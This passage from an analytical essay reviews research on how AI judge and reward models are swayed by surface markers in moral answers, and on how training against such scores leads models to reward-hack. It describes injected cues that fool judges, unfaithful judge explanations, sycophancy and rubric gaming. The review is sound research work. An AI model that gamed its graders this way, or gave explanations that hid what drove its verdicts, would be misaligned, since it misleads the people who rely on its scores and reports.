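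| Vagueness | Makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones | Reward models conflicted with people in more than half of pairs |
| Sycophancy | Praises the user and agrees with them | Judge models chose it in about 75–85% of pairs, people in about 50% |

The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the marked version, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice conflicts with the human majority's. Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent over the five features, compared with the roughly 50 per cent that random choice would produce.

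The results for lists show why both measures are necessary. Models had a very strong preference for lists, but the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15 per cent of those pairs, because people preferred lists too. With sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer somewhat less often than people did, yet they disagreed with people in 40.6 per cent of pairs, because they and people often chose flattery in different pairs.

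A preference can be harmful even when miscalibration is low. The bulleted version of the nurse's dilemma left out the comparison that settled the dilemma. If people and reward models both prefer that version to the prose one because it is a list, miscalibration will be zero even though both chose the worse justification.

The conflict rate may be too high for features people don't care about. In most of the comparisons, annotators could call a tie, and the formula counts anything short of a majority for the marked version as a preference against it. A model that chose the marked version would then be counted as conflicting with people who saw no difference. Some pairs also differed in content. In the study's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol.

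Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, they had done so 54.4 per cent of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Reward models might also exaggerate a slight preference in the training data for answers with "therefore", but the study didn't test connectives or hedges.

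### Judges and expressions of uncertainty

For *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers took answers to factual questions, such as who proposed the first accurate model of DNA, and added either a confident phrase or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judge model also saw a reference answer, so it only had to check whether the two matched. The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 answers that people had marked correct.

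| Judge | Plain answer | With a confident phrase | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o accepted correct answers 19 percentage points less often when they were hedged. On a second set of answers, written by a different system, the drop was 6.6 points. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, accepted slightly more of the hedged answers in the first set. Hedging also raised the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o rejected from 82.1 to 88.6 per cent, but only because GPT-4o was more likely to reject any hedged answer.

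The wording hardly affected people. Nine people, three for each version, checked 100 answers, with an accuracy of 87.3 per cent for both the plain and the confident versions and 87.0 per cent for the hedged one.

When GPT-4o had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, hedging the correct one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 93.3 to 88.3 per cent. The effect can be much larger when the answers are closer in quality. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6 per cent of cases, but in only 22.8 per cent when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges.

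Some of the hedges were strong. A strict judge might mistake "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" for a refusal and reject the response. On factual questions, this is still an error if the right answer follows.

Moral answers are more complicated because adding "probably" to a moral verdict weakens the claim itself, whereas Watson and Crick proposed the model of DNA whether or not the writer sounds sure. A judge that scores a verdict differently with and without "probably" may therefore be responding to the claim rather than just the wording. Even so, GPT-4o's results strengthen the suspicion that some of the weak defences in Henselmans and colleagues' study scored badly for their wording, although that study used newer judge models.

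### "Wait, let me think"

Judges can also respond to phrases that imitate reflection. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that some judges favour whichever answer comes last. On one set of preference data, DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer 93 per cent of the time when it came second and 39 per cent when it came first. They suspected that the model treated earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models' preference for the second grew.

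The researchers call this "superficial reflection bias" and associate it with reasoning models. But on that data DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, favoured the second answer more than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did (85 per cent against 60). GPT-4o favoured the first. The cause may be something in DeepSeek's training data, as the researchers also suggest.

A larger study, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 models with six kinds of inserted text. Three were short cues, such as "wait wait" or "Let me think", placed between the two options. The other three were false arguments for the wrong option, placed after both options.

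The short cues lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent in the most vulnerable cases, which involved preference data, and typically by 2 to 9 per cent on factual questions. The reasoning model o1 fell from 79 to 65 per cent on preference data. The wrong option always came second in this part of the study, so accuracy could have fallen because the judges favoured whatever followed the cue or because the interruption made them more erratic. The models also ran with some randomness, so a few verdicts would have changed even without the cues.

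For the false arguments, the researchers randomised the order of the options. The most damaging argument was a brief endorsement such as "Most experts agree B is correct". On preference data, reasoning models kept their original choice 40 per cent of the time after reading one, compared with 60 per cent after a longer passage written to look like reconsideration. This is odd evidence for a bias towards the form of reasoning, because the brief endorsement is an appeal to authority and contains hardly any reasoning.

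*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studied judge models that assess answers to questions about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did.

In both studies by Wang and colleagues, the short cues appeared between the two answers. The studies therefore don't show what happens when "wait" appears inside an answer, as it would if a model told the nurse, "Wait, I should consider the promise."

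### Filling in the missing premise

Judge models can also give an argument credit for a step it doesn't contain. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 logic problems in which a program can check whether each step follows from the premises cited for it. In one example, a model cited A and B and concluded C, but never cited the rule it needed, "if A and B, then C". The program rejected the step, while the judge models accepted it.

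Wu and colleagues call this "gap-filling bias" and suggest that judges favour plausibility over logical entailment. They illustrate it with a worked example but don't measure how often it happens. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a judge rejected a valid step because the step combined several operations. The judge models agreed with human experts about a whole proof's validity in 71 to 84 per cent of cases, compared with about 95 per cent for the two versions of the checking program.

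Judges may be especially likely to fill gaps in moral arguments, because these arguments usually leave their principles unstated. The unsound answer to the nurse includes the argument that her colleague made a mistake, "and therefore a promise to him does not bind her". A judge could connect the two claims with a sensible principle, such as that nobody is bound by a promise to hide a danger to a patient. The inference would then look reasonable, but only because the judge supplied the principle. The answer never mentions a danger, and its wording suggests that a promise to someone who made a mistake isn't binding, which is much harder to defend.

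In the logic problem, the missing rule was among the premises the model had been given. The nurse's case comes with no list of premises, so the judge has to find the principle elsewhere, and different judges may supply different ones.

A strict logical checker that refused to supply missing premises would be no better, because it would reject the sound answer along with the unsound one, since neither states its principle. But if a judge supplies a premise without recording which one, nobody can check whether the writer would accept it or whether it is true.

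### Whether reasoning first protects a judge

Some evidence suggests that judge models are harder to fool when they think before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models with thinking mode on and off. This is a cleaner test than comparing two different models, because everything else about the judge stays the same.

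With thinking on, the largest model gave consistent verdicts about 91 per cent of the time across six kinds of distortion, up from about 85 per cent. Consistency rose most, from 73.9 to 83.5 per cent, when the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words. Accuracy also improved by about 10 points. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of judge models, likewise cites several studies in which judges agreed more closely with people after writing out a rationale. In *LogicGraph*, switching on thinking raised one judge's agreement with experts on whole proofs from 71.5 to 83.6 per cent.

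This seems to contradict the fake-reasoning study, in which reasoning models were about 10 per cent less likely than ordinary ones to keep their verdicts after a short cue. But Jayarao and colleagues didn't test phrases that imitate reflection. The fake-reasoning study also mostly compared separately trained models, so other differences between the models may have contributed to its result.

Wang, Lou and colleagues compared two reasoning models, as judges, with ordinary models they were built from or are closely related to. The researchers falsely told each judge that most people favoured the worse answer.

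| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 70% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 75% | 19% |
| R1-70B, built on Llama 3.3 (reasoning) | 73% | 29% |

These figures are for one preference dataset. Across four such datasets, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its ordinary counterpart in seven of eight comparisons. Wang, Lou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning did not improve robustness here. Judging by their figures, it appears to have helped, though not nearly enough.

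Reasoning first may therefore protect a judge against padding and appeals to popular opinion while leaving it vulnerable to text that resembles its own reasoning. In examples from the fake-reasoning study, judges repeated an inserted phrase such as "Many experts believe A is better" as part of their own analysis. Switching to a reasoning judge could reduce the advantage of a long answer to the nurse but increase the advantage of one that includes "on reflection".

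Thinking was not the most effective method for safety questions, which include whether a model should refuse a request. On these, the largest Qwen model scored 95.3 per cent with a rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7 per cent with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the difference to the rubric's specific criteria, which told the judge what a good refusal contains.

### Whether a judge's stated reasons explain its verdict

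Judge models often give reasons for their verdicts, which a developer might read to catch bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They gave six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. They attached invented labels to the answers in each pair, for example that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels and asked the judge again.

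Swapping the dates on the stories led to a 71-percentage-point change in how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story, and it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Across all the judges and labels, the average shift was about 18 points for factual explanations and 23 for stories. The judges mentioned the labels in 10 per cent of their reasons for the factual pairs and 2 per cent of those for the stories.

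Judges' reasons can also mention features that have little effect on their choices. Qwen3-235B mentioned the writers' supposed ethnicity in 46 per cent of its reasons for the factual pairs, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. If judges' reasons are a poor guide to the effect of a visible label, they are unlikely to reveal the effect of a connective such as "therefore".

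Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied how a model's explanation changes when its verdict stays the same. Five small models compared pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of each other, with or without labels for the kind of system that had written them. Changing the labels changed the explanations substantially, even when the verdict stayed the same. The reported average difference, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to believe, because by the study's formula it would mean the two explanations pointed in nearly opposite directions. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

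Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone. When judges were only asked to choose between the summaries, these changes moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards the altered one. When the instructions also told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the changes moved 8 to 14 per cent. Up to 70 per cent of those judges' explanations used language that fitted the alteration. A judge might describe padding as detail, or an assertive tone as precision.

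Tapwal and colleagues say these judges reason through the criteria before deciding, but the instructions printed in the paper ask for the verdict before the explanation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against having judges reason first. When a judge had to record its evidence before giving any scores, the alterations changed at most 2 per cent of verdicts. The study gives no margins of error, and the differences between the methods are small enough that they could be due to chance.

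A judge model's praise for a moral answer therefore needs checking like any other claim. If the model rates the unsound answer to the nurse as "carefully reasoned", someone should check which reason the praise refers to.

### Carrying the evidence over to moral text

Hardly any of this evidence concerns moral justification. The experiments used general questions, trivia, logic problems, summaries and short stories, and none added or removed "because" and "therefore" in a moral argument while keeping the argument itself the same. Yet Zhu and Lazar describe rubric scoring by judge models as standard for open-ended evaluation, and benchmarks such as *MoReBench* depend on it.

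Two findings suggest that the effects would be larger in moral text. Labels influenced judges more on stories than on factual explanations, and fake reasoning did more harm on preference data than on questions with a known answer. Judges had less to check their verdicts against with the stories and preference data, which is also true of moral questions. On the other hand, most of the judges in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models were generally less sensitive to hedges, and GPT-5 was among the most robust in the fake-reasoning study. Style also has less room to influence a judge when it uses a rubric to check whether an answer mentions the patient's risk than when it simply picks the better answer.

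A direct test could use sets of four answers like those to the nurse, with a sound and an unsound answer each written with and without connectives. Comparing the two sound answers would show how much connectives raise a score. Comparing the plain sound answer with the unsound one that has connectives would show whether connectives can reverse the ranking. If a judge gave the plain sound answer 7 out of 10 and the plain unsound one 4, connectives would have to add more than three points to the unsound answer to rank it first.

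Specialists would also need to confirm that each edit left the reasons unchanged, which is harder for hedges than for connectives. Soundness ratings would have to come from people who had assessed the premises and conclusion apart from the wording. A separate group should compare the same finished answers as the judge model, to show whether the model responds to connectives more than readers do.

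A single overall score could hide where the effect occurs. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, raters judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash significantly worse than the public at weighting moral considerations, but found no significant difference at giving reasons for them. A judge might likewise be easier to mislead about whether an answer properly weighs the patient's danger than about whether it mentions that danger. Asking the judge about each task separately would show whether this happens.

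The test would need more dilemmas than most of these studies used. If a judge chose the version with connectives in 60 per cent of 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 per cent (almost no preference) to 70 per cent.

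## What happens when a model is trained on a score that markers can raise

A judge model makes a single error when it gives an unsound answer an extra point for containing "therefore". Training on such scores can lead another model to produce answers like this regularly, because the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether this happens depends on how much a marker adds to the score, and on how easily the model can produce a marker compared with a better reason.

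### The price of a marker

Suppose a judge scores moral answers by the formula

score = 2 × substance + markers.

Suppose a judge gives two points for each unit of substance, meaning the quality of the reasons, and one point for each marker, meaning a connective, hedge or bullet. Suppose also that one unit of effort adds either 0.1 units of substance or one whole marker. Putting that effort into substance raises the score by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while putting it into markers raises the score by 1. Adding markers is therefore five times as effective, even though substance has twice the weight. The judge would have to multiply substance by more than 10 to make improving the reasons the better way to raise the score.

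An improvement takes a language model more "effort" if it turns up more rarely among the answers the model writes to one question during training. The model doesn't budget this effort as a student would. If eight answers to the nurse all mention the risk of bleeding but differ in how often they use "therefore", their scores will differ mostly because of "therefore". An answer that makes a new point, such as that the colleague may have given other patients double doses, might appear once in a hundred attempts.

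The calculation also assumes that every extra marker adds another point to the score. If the judge stopped giving credit after the fifth connective, the model could raise its score further only by improving the substance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how a real reward changed when researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases, before any training. The reward was the weighted sum of the rubric criteria that the medical advice met.

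| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Rewording it without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Naming a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Naming only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Adding an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Deleting the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than a harmless rewording did, while merely mentioning something specific raised it far more. If a moral rubric worked the same way, an answer to the nurse could score higher by naming an antidote to the blood thinner, even without saying when the patient would need it. It could also leave out the advice to tell the doctor and lose almost no points.

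These edits changed content, so they don't show how much adding "because" alone would change the reward. Naming a general topic earned no reward, which suggests that vague phrases such as "there are ethical considerations here" would earn little from a rubric with specific criteria.

### A model that judged its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested how such training affects moral text in October 2026. They hoped that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge well. They started with a small open model, Gemma-4 4B, and the 156 dilemmas from classic novels that had passed their logic check. They paired each dilemma with each of five ethical theories, which gave 780 prompts, and instructed the model to argue from the theory in each prompt.

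Training worked like a tournament.

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The same model then acts as the judge. It compares all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 56 comparisons. In each, it considers the 15 qualities in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy and picks a winner on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affects the reward.
3. If the judge changes its choice when the order changes, the pair counts as a tie.
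4. A relative of the Bradley–Terry formula, with an allowance for ties, turns the results into a strength for each answer.
5. The algorithm subtracts a length penalty, then compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven and makes the better answers more likely.

With s as the strength of an answer, the reward is

r = s − 0.3 × (length − average length of the eight) / standard deviation of their lengths.

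An answer one standard deviation longer than average therefore loses 0.3. The judge was also instructed to ignore length, and to consider style only where one of the 15 qualities concerned it.

The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and other people had rated. For about two thirds of the pairs, it chose the same argument regardless of which came first, and in those it agreed with the human ratings 78.5 per cent of the time. Agreement was 93.3 per cent where people strongly preferred one argument, but 55.0 per cent, little better than guessing, where they had only a slight preference.

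The judge could evidently detect large differences in quality. Training may depend more on small differences, since eight answers by the same model to the same prompt are likely to be closer in quality than arguments by different people. The researchers didn't validate the judge on the model's own answers.

### From "because" to "must"

The researchers tracked 101 features of wording, syntax and layout. The model went through the training dilemmas twice, so they could compare its first and second answers to the same prompts. They also trained two variants, one on dilemmas written by a model instead of dilemmas from novels, and one in which training adjusted the model's thinking as well as its visible answers. 58 of the features changed in the same direction in all three runs.

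The table shows some of the changes in the main run. A few of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

| Marker | Change from first to second pass, by ethical theory |
|---|---|
| "because" | Down 22–29% under four of the five theories |
| "though", "although" | Down 11–39% |
| "even if", "no matter" | Down 30–50% |
| "thus" and similar words | Up 4–15% under four theories, down 3% under virtue ethics |
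| "must", "should" | Up 24–49% |
| "can", "may", "might" | Up 12–27% under four theories, down 13% under Kantian ethics |
| Bullet items | Up 4–50% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe the result as a register, a recurring combination of wording, syntax and layout that suits a purpose, in this case giving verdicts. An early answer about the nurse might have been, "She should tell the doctor because the patient may bleed, although she did promise to keep quiet." A later answer might keep the reason but leave out the promise, as in "The patient may bleed. Thus she must tell the doctor."

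"Because" became rarer and "thus" more common, though both can express the same link between a reason and a verdict. Counting only "because" would have made it look as if the model was giving fewer reasons, while a combined count of all connectives could have hidden the change.

Much of the increase in "must" and "should" came with longer answers. The increase was 1.01 standard deviations overall but only 0.26 after adjusting for length. During training, the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty couldn't prevent this because it compares each answer only with the other seven. If all eight grow by 100 words, none of them is penalized for it.

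The reward partly explains the model's new register. Among the eight answers to each prompt, those that used "must" and "should" more often tended to score higher, and this feature had the strongest positive association with the reward. Half of the 58 features were significantly associated with the reward, and 82 per cent of those shifted in the rewarded direction during training.

Bullets are an exception, becoming more common during training even though answers with more bullets scored slightly lower. The increase may have accompanied some other change, since headings and, under most theories, numbered lists became rarer at the same time. The growth of a marker during training therefore doesn't prove that the judge scored answers higher for using it.

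The judge's separate verdicts suggest that it rewarded more than style. Its overall choice correlated most strongly with its verdict on dialectic (0.94), then logic (0.68), then rhetoric (0.53). But dialectical quality includes answering likely objections, and the words that usually introduce objections became rarer. The model may have answered objections without conceding anything, or the judge may have counted a firm tone as a good reply. Someone would have to read the arguments to find out which happened, and the study includes no human ratings of them.

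### More decisive without better judgment

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside its training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
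| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row, which covers 680 ambiguous dilemmas, shows a real improvement, since the order of the options shouldn't affect what is right. The third row measures what the researchers call moral sycophancy, which training left almost unchanged. A sycophantic model sides with the nurse if she says her colleague pressured her into silence, and with the colleague if he says she betrayed him.

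The figures for framing depend heavily on the judge. The model scored its own answers for that row. A larger model that took no part in the training found acceptance of the user's framing far more often, in 54.3 per cent of answers before training and 58.6 per cent after. The two judges agreed poorly about individual answers but both found an increase, so the existence of an increase is more trustworthy than its size. The fall in accuracy on fables doesn't depend on a judge, because each fable comes with a reference moral, but finding the moral of a fable is a different task from advising a nurse.

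De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to use is the one in the prompt. If a nurse writes that her patient is fine, the model can accept her claim without effort, but to question it, the model has to know that bleeding can start later. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested whether models accept the user's framing more often as they become more decisive during training.

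Consistency was also easy to obtain without training. With four carefully chosen example answers in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict when the options were reordered only 2.1 per cent of the time. With similar examples, its sycophancy rate also fell to 26.8 per cent, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of answers. A model can therefore become more consistent without getting better at questioning what it is told.

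The evidence comes from one small model, with a single run for each setting. Both variants reproduced much of the register and the gain in consistency, and neither became less sycophantic, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. But the model judged its own outputs in every run, and an independent judge might have rewarded a different style. There are also no human ratings, so the arguments may have improved even though the verdicts did not.

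### Rubrics that mostly reward including things

Surface markers should influence rubric scores less than they influence overall judgments. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how well rubrics protect against gaming during training. "Reward hacking" means that a model raises its score without improving what the score should measure.

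In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to check whether its answers met a set of criteria. A panel of three newer models checked the same criteria. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited early in training, and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

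Some of the judges' errors would matter for moral reasoning. In 17.9 per cent of the wrongly credited cases, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated, much like the judges that filled in missing premises in logic problems. In another 16.6 per cent, the answer stated the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. A judge making this mistake could credit the nurse's answer for explaining why the patient's risk outweighs the promise when the answer only asserts that it does.

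Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with that judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

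Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the kind of criteria rubrics contain. They sorted 12,956 criteria into those that reward an answer for containing something and those that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something undesirable is absent.

| Kind of criterion | Share of the rubrics' weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
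| Claim is true, or something is absent | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

A rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer might be false or irrelevant. In the nurse's case, "mentions the promise" is an easy criterion to write and to meet with a bullet point. The rubric writer is unlikely to anticipate the unsound answer's claim that a promise to someone who made a mistake isn't binding.

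This explanation rests on correlations, since the researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once. The judges without rubrics were also language models, but their preference for the shorter answers is still fairly convincing, because judge models often favour longer ones.

### Whether adding up the points is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal but explains it differently. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then scored it on criteria like those used in training and on separate criteria written by doctors. The first score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the second fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

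By this account, because the reward is a sum, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up for it with easier points. The researchers tested this by changing how the criteria were combined while keeping their wording the same. When all the criteria in a group had to hold before any of them counted, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent made almost no difference, so length alone wasn't responsible.

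The experiment is good evidence that addition contributes to the problem. But grouping the criteria removed only about a third of the loss, so missing criteria could account for some of the rest.

The damage also varied by subject. Two judge models compared answers from the original and trained models without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
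|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges thought that rubric training had improved dialogue and writing. Moral advice resembles medicine, since one overlooked fact can make a long answer useless, but it also resembles dialogue. These results don't settle whether medicine or dialogue is the better comparison. The judges disagreed almost completely about science, which is another reason not to rely on a single judge.

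### Training on a moral rubric

Moral rubrics share some of these features. *MoReBench* adds up weighted criteria, and only about 9 per cent of them have negative weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used the benchmark to train two models. Their judge was a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's decisions, which it matched 87 per cent of the time on the main scenarios.

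Their reward gave the negative criteria more influence by taking the weighted share of positive criteria that an answer met and subtracting the weighted share of negative criteria that it triggered. An answer that triggered every negative criterion would therefore lose as much as it could gain by meeting every positive one, even if there were few negative criteria.

With the most successful of five training algorithms, one model's score on the main scenarios rose from 0.37 to 0.67 and the other's from 0.44 to 0.69. Some of these large gains may reflect better reasoning, but the study reports no rating of the arguments apart from the rubric score, so it can't show how much of the improvement does.

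Zhang and colleagues also examined six answers to a dilemma in which a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. All six described the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options and ended with the same compromise, an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. The researchers say the answers consider many perspectives on the surface but lack real diversity.

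An answer to the nurse that followed the same template would list everyone affected, give the case for silence and the case for reporting, and suggest speaking to the colleague privately before telling the doctor. That advice might be good if the colleague is in the next room and dangerous if he has gone home, but the answer would look equally balanced either way.

Six answers to one question are weak evidence about a training method. All six came from trained models, so the comparison doesn't show that training produced the template. The models may already have used it before training. The compromise may also be the best course for the blogger, in which case the agreement between the answers isn't a flaw.

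A model trained on a rubric could also learn to repeat the rubric's words. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this surface pattern matching, and give the example of a model that writes that it has ensured safety without doing the reasoning. In ethics, the equivalent would be a model that writes "I have weighed the promise against the patient's safety" but does no weighing before or after that sentence. Shan and Shao describe their account as a synthesis of earlier work, and don't measure how common the behaviour is.

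### What happens when developers penalise one marker

A developer can subtract points for padding if a model learns to pad its answers, but the effort calculation suggests that training may then reward a different marker. Suppose the judge stops giving credit for connectives but still gives half a point per unit of effort spent sounding confident. Effort spent on substance still earns only 0.2 points per unit, so training now favors sounding confident instead.

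In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report a case that fits this pattern. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from its score proportional to the length of each answer. They did four runs each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
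| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In the third row, 0.5 would mean that the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and 1 would mean that it always distinguished them. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became slightly more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

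The researchers conclude that pressure to exploit the reward moved from length to confidence. They point out that this shift is likely because penalising length discourages hedging. The experiment establishes this mechanism less clearly than the result, because a shorter answer also gives the model less room to recall facts or work through a question, which could lower accuracy even if confidence had stayed the same.

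The problem is hard to detect with ordinary tests because developers usually check a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, and the trained model will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another marker and a harmful overcorrection can all look identical on the fixed set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer in it. None of the 30 published attempts to correct such biases that they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

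They also analysed 14,375 pieces of moral advice that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This makes sense, since telling people they behaved well needs less explanation than telling them they didn't.

A penalty on length could therefore favour answers that tell users what they want to hear. If the nurse had already decided to keep quiet, "You gave your word, and loyalty matters" would be shorter than an explanation of why the patient is still in danger. The Reddit analysis shows only that the two features are correlated, and in the training experiment the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

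De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also penalised length, and their model became more willing to accept the user's framing. The penalty offset the judge's preference for longer answers within each group of eight. But they didn't train a model without the penalty, so there is no way to tell whether it made the model use "must" more or agree with the user more.

### A reward that includes the choice

Training on moral reasoning can change more than style. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between two actions as a particular ethical theory would, with separate versions for utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duty) and virtue ethics. They trained each version on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 new ones, using only dilemmas on which the theories disagreed.

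The reward gave an answer 3 points for choosing the action that fitted the theory, subtracted 1 for choosing the other action, and subtracted 3 if the choice was unclear. It also added 0.3 for each different keyword associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2, which takes seven keywords to reach.

| Choice | No keywords | Seven keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the theory | 3 | 5 |
| Conflicts with the theory | −1 | 1 |
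| Unclear | −3 | −1 |

The keyword part directly rewards a surface marker. An and Du capped it so that it could never make up for a wrong choice, and the table shows that a wrong choice with every keyword still scores lower than a right choice with none. But once a model usually makes the right choice, only keywords separate the scores of its answers. The quality of the reasons never affects the reward. An unclear choice also scores lower than a wrong one, which creates an incentive to sound decisive even when there are good grounds for doubt.

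The trained models carried their theories over to new dilemmas. The score for agreement with utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The score for virtue ethics did not rise above its starting value of 0.586, perhaps because the original model already favored it.

These scores come from a formula that makes the three theories' scores add up to 1 and magnifies the differences between them. They are therefore not percentages of correct choices, and the underlying changes in behaviour were smaller than they suggest. The researchers also reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which favours scores that were high by chance. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then declined. Even so, the utilitarian gain is too large for these problems to explain easily.

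The result is encouraging because the test measured choices, and adding a keyword to an answer doesn't change which action it recommends. So a model can learn something beyond the marker even when the reward includes the marker. The result doesn't show that the justifications were sound, or that the keywords helped, since there was no run without them.

The method also needs a correct choice for every training dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied these choices by reasoning within each theory, so the trained model learned Claude's interpretation of utilitarianism or deontology. In the nurse's case, a developer would first have to decide which theory the model should apply. A model that had learned that theory perfectly could still recommend telling the doctor, give a bad reason, and receive full marks.

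## How to separate the argument from its markers

When an answer has both good reasons and many connectives, readers can't tell from its score which of the two raised it. Researchers can separate their effects by controlling for other features statistically, by changing one while holding the other fixed, or by scoring a version of the argument that doesn't keep the original wording.

### Controlling for length

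Suppose specialists rate the soundness of 500 ordinary answers to moral dilemmas, and a program counts the connectives. Connectives correlate with quality at 0.4, which looks promising. But they also correlate with length at 0.7, and length correlates with quality at 0.5. A partial correlation estimates how closely connectives and quality go together once length has predicted what it can of each:

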